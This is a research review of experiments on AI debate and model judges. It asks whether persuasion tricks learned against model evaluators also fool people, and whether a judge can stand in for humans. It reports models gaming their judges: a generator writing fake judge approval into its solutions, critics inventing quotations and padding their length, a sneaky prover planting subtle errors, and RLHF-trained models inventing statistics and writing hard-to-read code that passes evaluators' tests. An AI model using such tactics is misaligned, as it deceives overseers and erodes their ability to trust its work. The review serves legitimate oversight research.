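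Models from the same developer shared more errors, which supports choosing a second judge from a different developer. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for who developed them. As models improve, a capable second judge whose errors are independent of the first's may become harder to find.

Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models on grading tasks. The two types agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and their errors were correlated. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the grading rules, or disagreement among the raters who supplied the labels.

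People may also make some of these shared errors. A tempting wrong option on a test can mislead both people and models, and an argument that exploits the same temptation could persuade both. Agreement between models can't show which errors people share.

### What a second model can and cannot show

Suppose the earlier best-of-16 example has a second model judge, and the two judges' ratings of arguments for the same answer have a correlation of 0.7. This agreement could come from features that also persuade people, features that persuade only models, or both. The table shows how often each judge would pick the selected argument over a random one, under the same bell-curve assumptions.

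| Correlation between models | Part that people share | Second model picks the selected argument | People pick the selected argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 83% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 83% | 50% |

The second model's verdicts are the same in every row, so only people's verdicts, which range from strong agreement to chance, can distinguish the three cases. Adding more model judges would not help if they all shared the same weakness.

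A second judge model is more useful for finding exploits than for ruling them out. If a debater's gain in persuasiveness disappears when an equally capable model judges, the debater has probably learned something specific to the training judge, and researchers can look for it in the transcripts. Human judges might still agree with the training judge, however.

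## Which exploits do debaters learn in longer training, and would they work on people?

In the 2026 training experiments, models learned to impersonate the judge, overwhelm it with text, invent quotations and raise objections that didn't matter. People would probably see through the crudest tricks, but they might accept a fluent solution with a gap in it or an objection that merely sounds serious. These claims about people are inferences, because every judge in the experiments was a model.

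### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The experiments from 2023 to 2025 put fairly mild pressure on the judge. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model long enough that the judge began to fail.

The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played two roles on competition mathematics problems. As the generator, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. In both roles it could first reason in private. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge's weights stayed fixed, and it could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

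The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The generator could choose its answer, whereas the debaters in the hidden-story experiments had to defend whichever answer they were given.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained one generator without a critic and another with verified rewards, which came from an answer key instead of the judge. In the other runs, they used the answer key only for measurement.

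They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong solutions it accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A value of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The invented figures below show why this measure is more informative than the reward. They describe a judge's verdicts on 100 solutions, before and after a generator learns to exploit the judge.

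| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 56 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 3 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The reward rises by more than half, although the generator solves no more problems. The judge's accuracy falls only a little, because most solutions are correct and a lenient judge gets those right, but its MCC falls by half.

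Something similar happened in the real runs without a critic. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% with verified rewards, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

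The two-point difference between the peaks is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because those statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice. A method that peaks and then declines is hard to use on a task without an answer key, because nobody would know when to stop training.

### What the generator learned without a critic

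The generator's most striking habit was adding comments that approved its own work, written as if by the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of its outputs did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also expressed great confidence, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes said the problem was flawed.

In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, each on top of the last, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, assuming that the secretary always typed letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, there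 are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

The generator followed its reasoning with a long series of invented remarks in which the critic and the judge called the logic sound and the win easy. The real judge retraced the steps, repeated the assumption and accepted the answer, even though it had been instructed to ignore persuasive language and told that the critic did not appear in the transcript.

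The judge also checked less as training went on. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since its weights never changed, changes in the solutions it was reading must have caused this.

Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest this may be because the judge makes the same mistakes on every question, while each problem needs its own solution. If so, training mainly teaches general habits that work on this judge, so they may not work as well on people.

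The generator exploited the judge even faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparing answers therefore gives little protection unless someone also argues against them.

### What the critic learned

With the critic present, the generator stopped impersonating anyone, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

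Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, so the reward evidently influenced its behavior more than the instructions did.

Two published debates show the critic raising a valid objection and a false one. In the first, the generator found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected that this was impossible because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked the objection and correctly rejected the answer. In the second, the generator solved a logarithm problem correctly, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

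These results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But a strict limit can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

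Even with the limits, the critic did not always argue well. Kenton and colleagues report that it used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy remained stable.

The critic behaved worst with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes, and the judge was easily swayed either way.

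Letting the generator reply raised this judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a reply. The generator used its reply to respond in capitals and accuse the critic, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

The researchers tolerate a dishonest critic because they would discard its arguments after training and use only the generator's first answer. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. On this view, the critic's tricks do little harm as long as correct solutions still get more reward than wrong ones. For example, a critic might reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 10%. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but training would still favour them over wrong ones.

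### Critics that attack everything

Wells and colleagues observed this combination in an experiment from about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more with a critic, but the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions.

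The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, usually as incomplete or short of a proper proof. In a longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice. It agreed with the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. Both habits also appeared, though more slowly, with a stronger judge that was a copy of the model the debaters started from. The published curves come from a single run of each protocol, so they are better evidence that these behaviours can occur than of how often they do.

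Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' judge accepted too many wrong answers, while Wells and colleagues' critic made their judge reject too many correct ones. Human judges could make either mistake, and a person who is hard to fool with a bad solution could still be misled by an objection to a good one.

### Exploits that appear without training

In work published by the research group Arcadia Alignment, Gould and colleagues used best-of-N to look for similar problems without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers could then calculate which solution and critique best-of-N would select, with N up to 20 for solutions.

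On ten programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge liked most raised the win rate but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics with fixed weights were no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator. The methods may explain the difference. Best-of-N selects an output separately for each question, so it can't train a generator into a habit that defeats the same critic every time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method could miss exploits that work across many questions.

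In one of the programming examples, the most effective critique correctly said that a program was wrong but miscalculated the right answer. The program was supposed to compute how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The critique tested it on a centre point with two neighbours and gave the correct value as 4 and the program's output as 6. The judge's confidence in the program fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. The correct value is actually 5, because the walk reaches one neighbour on its first step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The judge answered with a single word, so it had no room to check the calculation.

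A precise counterexample would probably impress a person too. Someone who checked the sum could confirm that the program was wrong, but might lose trust in the critique after finding its mistake.

### Which exploits does training find first?

A judge can have many weaknesses that a model never learns to exploit in training. To predict which one a model would exploit first, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which the model produces a certain kind of bad answer before training by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying the result by the number of responses per training step gives what they call exposure, the expected number of times per step that the exploit earns a reward.

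Suppose the model writes 256 responses per training step. The judge accepts exploit A 90% of the time, but the model uses it only once in 1,000 responses, so A is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. The judge accepts exploit B only 30% of the time, but the model uses it once in 100 responses, so B is rewarded about 0.8 times per step. The model should learn B first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to A.

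The researchers trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges and watched for 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols or an unsupported claim to be correct. In the main experiment, the model exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploit in six of those runs.

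The exploits all occurred on hard problems. The training method scores each response relative to others on the same problem, so a trick that is accepted gains the largest advantage when few honest attempts succeed. This is a concern because debate is meant for supervising difficult tasks.

The small model almost never wrote these empty answers on its own (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. The results therefore help predict which available exploit a model will use first, but are little help in predicting when a model will come up with a new one. Another limitation is that the researchers trained the models without an opponent.

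Because people's reactions don't affect this calculation, training can find an exploit that fails completely on people, as long as the model sometimes writes it and the AI judge often accepts it. Still, models learn to write from human text, so the tricks they are most likely to try at first may include familiar human rhetoric.

Longer training could weaken the connection between what persuades an AI judge and what persuades people. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a later exploit that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one. If this also happens in debate, a debater might begin with ordinary rhetoric and move towards whatever works best on its particular judge. Anthropic's short 2023 runs produced debaters that conceded a point and then reversed it, while the longer Google DeepMind runs produced impersonation. These results fit such a shift, but the experiments differ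 in too many other ways to test it.

### Would people fall for the same tricks?

None of these studies showed the trained models' arguments to human judges. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and generator have similar designs and training data, and that people supervising a much more capable AI might make different mistakes. The assessments below are therefore inferences from what each trick involves and from limited evidence on human judges in other debates.

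Impersonation is the least likely to work on people. A language model receives the instructions, the solution and any comments as one continuous text, so it can mistake an invented verdict for a real one. A person reading a clearly labelled page would see that the praise was part of the solution. The rambling remarks in the letters example would probably make most people more suspicious. If so, the habit would make the generator more persuasive to the model but less persuasive to people. A subtler version, such as a claim that experts had already checked the answer, might work better.

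The effect of length on people is harder to predict because it is still unknown whether they share the models' preference for longer arguments. A conscientious reader might lose patience with a critic that wrote ten paragraphs about a short solution, while someone short of time might assume that so many objections couldn't all be wrong. Paid annotators often have many debates to read, so the word limits that protect model judges seem sensible for people too.

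Whether an invented quotation fools someone probably depends on how easily they can check it. In the mathematics debates, the solution is right above the critique, so a careful person could find the false quotation in seconds. The judge that accepted these quotations could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words, so the fairest human comparison may be someone who skims. In a debate about a hidden story, a person could check the quotation only with the checking program. Anyone auditing long records of an AI agent's work could have a similar problem, because the source may be available but too long to search.

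Capitals, bold type and demands for a particular verdict would probably have little effect on people, and might annoy them. Rhetoric and style rarely misled the judges in the New York University debates. A calm, confident tone is more dangerous, especially in a subject the reader doesn't know well, because someone who can't follow a proof has to rely on other signs that it is sound, such as confidence. People would also be more likely than Wells and colleagues' judge to remember that a critic had just endorsed the solution it was now attacking, and to ask why it had changed its position.

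Quibbles could work better on people than they did on the normal Google DeepMind judge. That judge could try to solve the problem itself, which could reveal that an objection didn't affect the answer. A person who can't do this may not know which objections matter, and a complaint that a proof is incomplete is often true in some minor sense. A quibble should also sway someone deciding whether a solution is fully justified more easily than someone deciding whether its final answer is right.

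The shortcuts in the generator's solutions are the exploits most likely to fool people. The wrong assumption in the letters problem is natural, and the rest of the solution follows from it correctly, so readers who hadn't solved the problem themselves could easily accept it. Shortcuts were also among the few exploits that the generator kept when it trained with a critic. If researchers use only the generator's first answers, the exploits it kept are the ones people will see. Debate training may therefore remove exploits that people would notice anyway while leaving some mistakes that they would miss. The published results can't settle this because they don't include how often the remaining wrong answers relied on shortcuts, and nobody has asked people to judge those answers.

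## How did people judge models trained without an opponent against a model evaluator?

In two studies from 2024, researchers trained a model against an automated evaluator and then had people judge its output, a step that debate research has lacked. In both studies, some of what the model learned also worked on people. In one, solutions written for a small model to check became easier for people to check as training went on. In the other, people approved wrong answers more often after training. The model had no opponent in either study, so the results are closer to consultancy than to debate.

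### Writing solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems so that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check the solutions. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

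In each round of training, the verifier first learned from an answer key to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The prover then trained against that verifier in two roles. In both, it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky prover was told to include a subtle flaw in an otherwise coherent solution. In the next round, a new verifier trained on a mixture that included the latest provers' solutions, so a trick that had fooled the previous verifier was less likely to work again.

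The reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for the same problem and role. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or wrong | Below average | −1 | −1 |

Under this rule, a helpful prover gets a lower reward for an unconvincing correct solution (−1) than for a convincing wrong one (−0.8). Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it made training work better. When they put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style. They suspect that the verifier could then tell the two apart without checking the mathematics.

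Two published examples show how the sneaky prover changed. In an early one, the problem was to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% were sold. The prover wrote several rambling paragraphs about fate and the seller's relatives, and the verifier still gave them a high score. This looks like a judge-specific exploit, since few people would find it convincing. In a later example, two flatmates needed enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covered 400. The prover gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its solution had them buy four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that mistake, which someone in a hurry could easily miss.

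### Did people find the solutions clearer too?

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were valid. They had 45 seconds per solution, no calculator or scratch paper, and no feedback. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the prover. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements.

As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. Because accuracy rose over the rounds but ended near its starting level, the early rounds must have made solutions harder to judge.

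That is still much better than training for correct answers alone, which made solutions longer and eventually unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues chart human accuracy by round without stating the figures. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. The prover trained for clarity kept about half of the performance gain from correctness-only training.

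These results don't directly measure persuasiveness, because Kirchner and colleagues report only people's combined accuracy on correct and wrong solutions. People could have become more accurate by accepting more correct solutions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

The sneaky prover's solutions give a more direct measure because most of them were wrong, so a drop in accuracy means that people accepted more of them. Human accuracy on these solutions started comparatively high and fell over the rounds, which suggests that deception learned against a small model also transferred to people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy without any change in the solutions, and if they improved with practice, the true decline was larger than the measured one. Kirchner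 and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but they report the decline in their abstract without this warning.

The same pilot included a version of the training closer to debate, in which the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. Human accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This is weak evidence against transfer, given the pilot's problems and because accuracy isn't the same as approval.

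The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover learned to fill its solutions with repetitive promises to define useful concepts. It solved many problems when trained with a verifier its own size, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues hadn't tuned the training for these sizes, so the failures may be avoidable. Still, writing for a weaker model evidently doesn't produce clear text for people unless the weaker model can check the solutions.

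In a follow-up paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the loss of performance by separating solving from explaining, much as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in roughly the original way.

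The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Its reward penalises convincing translations of wrong answers, but less than unconvincing ones. Better presentation could therefore lead people to accept more mistakes, and only a human experiment could rule this out.

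### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, usually optimises a model against an automatic substitute for human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes the model better at its task or only better at seeming right.

In the first task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. It had first learned to imitate arguments from the New York University debates. Each later training run used one of two reward models. The task-specific one imitated human verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the general one learned from users' comparisons of chatbot responses on the website Chatbot Arena.

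In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the people in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's ratings (0.63). Actual correctness had a lower correlation with human ratings (0.49).

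After the question-answering model was trained, 35 freelancers judged it. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but few people could read its 5,000 tokens in that time. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task and didn't tell people which version of the model they were judging.

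| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance.

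The first two rows also indicate which outputs gained approval. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, T the share of correct outputs that people approve, and F the share of wrong ones that they approve. Then

approval rate = pT + (1 − p)F

error rate = p(1 − T) + (1 − p)F

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p(2T − 1), which depends only on the correct outputs. Training barely changed p, which was about half for the questions, so the published changes imply that approval of correct answers rose by about two points with the general reward and fell by about ten with the task-specific one. Approval of correct programs hardly changed. Almost all the additional approval therefore went to wrong outputs.

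Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and showed people outputs for 160 of the questions in each task. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Their arguments about the stories were generally unconvincing, and people often chose "unsure". So training alone doesn't make a model more persuasive to people, because the reward has to favour something that people also respond to.

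### What the models learned to do

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its claim. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, and the evidence it invented was relevant. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support its answer and made causal errors that were harder to notice.

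*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes models indifferent to truth, which leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as flattery. The invented statistics fit that description because they helped the model's case whether or not they were true.

On programming tasks, the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the three to five tests people tried. It also avoided mistakes that people commonly look for, such as reading past the end of a list. Its programs had more complicated control flow and fewer separate functions, so people found them harder to follow and relied more on tests. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the mistake. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote.

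Some of this improvement came from models that argued poorly at first learning not to contradict themselves. Nearly any reader would prefer an argument that doesn't contradict itself, so it isn't surprising that human judges did too. A modern model that already argues coherently has less room to improve in this way, and more of what it learns might be specific to the evaluator.

### Was the training set-up flawed?

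Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models were given no story at all, so they couldn't assess whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

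They then made the training for the general reward more realistic by switching to Llama 3.1, giving both models the whole story and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying near 50%. (An appendix to the version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, gives a rise from 36% to 70%.) When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

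Chandna and colleagues say reward hacking had already disappeared in this last run, because they count a run as hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. But the reward rose and accuracy barely improved, which matches the original finding that training increased approval without making answers more correct.

Wen and colleagues replied that many developers truncate long texts. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check it. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never presents withholding the story as a deliberate choice. The paper's summary of its training data lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it doesn't explain the omission or mention the truncation.

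The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would mislead people this much. It does less to weaken the finding about transfer, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human experiment and reran only one of the three set-ups. In programming, the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

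Some of the conditions they criticise are also normal in debates about a hidden story. The judge doesn't have the text, and a debater assigned the wrong answer can increase its reward only by being more persuasive, as was the case for Wen and colleagues' model when the relevant part of the story was missing. An important difference is that debate judges have an opponent's argument to compare and a program that checks quotations.

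Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and usefulness in *RLHS*, without using human ratings in training. They trained a shopping chatbot, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the customer. The simulated customer grew more satisfied during training, but its purchases met its needs less often. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and usefulness improved.

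Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, and report that this change in training improved participants' outcomes and satisfaction. Training with a better-informed model evaluator can therefore benefit people too. The study provides less evidence on whether the original chatbot's false claims would have persuaded people as effectively as they persuaded the simulated customer, since the evidence for that persuasion comes mainly from the simulation.

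### Why the evaluator's training matters

Wen and colleagues' rewards came from human judgments or imitated human checking, so they probably shared some human weaknesses. If people are impressed by relevant-looking statistics, a reward model trained on their verdicts may learn to favour such statistics. A model that exploits this weakness will also mislead people. The connection is especially clear for the two-test reward, because a program that passes a few simple tests is likely to pass the similar tests a person writes.

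Kirchner and colleagues instead trained their verifier on an answer key, so its training did not directly teach it people's preferences. Early on, it accepted nonsense such as the lemonade solution. Retraining it on wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers removed many of its peculiar weaknesses. The errors left to the sneaky prover look more like sound reasoning and are also more likely to fool people. Making an evaluator more accurate can thus remove exploits that work only on that evaluator, while making the remaining deception more likely to transfer to people.

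The helpful prover benefited from the same process. As crude tricks stopped working, clear and correct steps, which people could also follow, became a better way to score well. But the process needed an answer key, which would not be available for the difficult questions that debate is meant to address.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their debate judge on human verdicts. Anthropic's 2023 debate judge learned from correct answers while the debaters trained, which makes it closer to Kirchner and colleagues' verifier. Tricks learned against a judge trained on human verdicts may be more likely to work on people than tricks learned against one trained only on correct answers, but no one has tested this by training the same debater against both kinds of judge and showing people the results.

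### What an opponent might have exposed

An opponent could have answered many of the misleading arguments in these studies. In the question-answering task, it could have quoted the part of the passage that the model left out, and a quotation checker would have marked invented quotations as unverified. In programming, it could have supplied a test that made the program fail. In the paint problem, it would only have needed to point out that 1,150/400 is less than 3.

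The debate experiments suggest that having an opponent would help. People in Khan and colleagues' trial were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, which have no opponent, and Arnesen and colleagues' consultants seemed to learn habits that worked mainly on their training judge. But Wen and colleagues' results show that habits learned without an opponent can also work on people, at least when the reward imitates human judgment.

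It is less clear how much an opponent would have helped under these time limits. A judge with three minutes and a long passage would benefit from an opponent that pointed to the decisive sentence. But the opponent would also have learned to persuade, and the judge would have to read its argument and decide whether it was honest in the same three minutes.

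## Can a model judge be trained to stand in for people?

A model judge can be trained to stand in for people to some extent. A large 2025 experiment on political opinions showed that a model trained on people's reactions can pick messages that are more persuasive to other people. In debate, researchers have trained a judge on human verdicts but haven't checked whether debaters optimised against it persuade people. Most attempts to train debate judges have aimed to make them more accurate rather than more like people.

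### Being right and being like people

A model judge can improve by picking the correct answer more often or by picking the answer that people would pick. These goals conflict when people pick the wrong answer. Suppose people pick the correct answer in 80 of 100 debates. The table compares three invented model judges on the same debates.

| Model judge | Correct verdicts | Mistakes shared with people | Agreement with people |
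|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Accurate | 95 | 1 | 77 |
| Humanlike | 80 | 16 | 92 |

Even the perfect judge matches only 80 of people's verdicts, because its verdict differs from theirs whenever they are wrong. The humanlike judge matches 92 because it also makes most of their mistakes.

Persuasiveness gained against the humanlike judge should transfer better to people, but some of it will be skill at misleading them. In the 20 debates that people get wrong, the humanlike judge rewards the dishonest debater 16 times, and the accurate judge does so once. The accurate judge is therefore better for training debaters to be honest, while the humanlike judge is more useful for predicting whether debaters would fool human judges.

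### Debate judges trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts from the New York University experiment and from Khan and colleagues' trials. They did this because the original model was overconfident when asked for a probability and sided with a lone consultant too often, 72% of the time.

After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out debates and consultancies. Its probabilities no longer clustered near 0% and 100%. The researchers got the best calibration by reading the probability the model assigned to each debater's name, instead of prompting it to state a number.

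These improvements don't show that the judge makes the same mistakes as people. Most of the human verdicts it learned from were correct, and only the wrong ones contain information about where people err. Many of those errors were probably particular to one person, which makes them hard to learn. The easiest way to fit such data may be to get better at finding the correct answer.

It is also unclear how often a humanlike judge should side with a consultant. People did so in 73% of sessions in the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, almost the same rate as the untrained GPT-4-Turbo. The error rates published in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* imply that practised judges sided with GPT-4 consultants only about 44% of the time. Correcting the model's tendency to agree could therefore make it more like the practised judges but less like the people in the COVID-19 experiment.

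The fine-tuned judge may not have imitated people well on unfamiliar arguments either. Before the preference training of Arnesen and colleagues' consultant, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time. The researchers suspect this was because the judge had learned from human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants, while this consultant was a much smaller model. They couldn't tell whether the judge was reacting to weaker arguments or only to a different style. The same problem would arise whenever further training changed the arguments.

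Khan and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-3.5 in two ways on 569 samples from the New York University debates. When they trained it to output the correct answer, it became about as accurate as an untrained Claude 2.1. When they trained it to imitate the human judge's written reasoning, it became less accurate. They think deliberation is difficult for language models and that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate.

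Alternatively, the model may have copied human mistakes along with the reasoning, which would be a success for a judge meant to resemble people. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured accuracy, not agreement with the human judges. It also didn't include a model trained only on people's verdicts.

Khan and colleagues also put solved examples in the judge's instructions, which raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points. They expected the best examples to be debates that human judges had got wrong. With up to four examples, these worked as well as randomly chosen ones, but beyond four they became less helpful. Choosing such debates shows the model the correct answer where people failed, so if this works as intended, it makes the judge less like a human one.

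### Plans for better stand-ins

After their 2024 debate paper, Google DeepMind researchers said they were training model judges to be better proxies for human judges, mainly for speed. They expected to use human judges when aligning a real model, and wanted much more validation before replacing them with model judges.

No one seems to have published such a judge. Kenton and colleagues used an off-the-shelf judge instead in their 2026 training experiments. They acknowledge that debate may work differently on tasks that involve value judgements or have no clear right answer. In a post about the work, they give the example of writing code that is maintainable and also passes tests. An answer key is of little use for such tasks, so a judge would probably have to learn from people.

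A project at Brown University, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, also aims to build realistic models of how people judge debates and use them to train and evaluate AI systems. The group planned to release a first version, including a modelling framework, by September 2026. Its October paper includes a dataset of debates and human verdicts but no trained judge.

### Choosing messages with a model of human reactions

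The best evidence that a model can be trained to stand in for people comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, using 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most.

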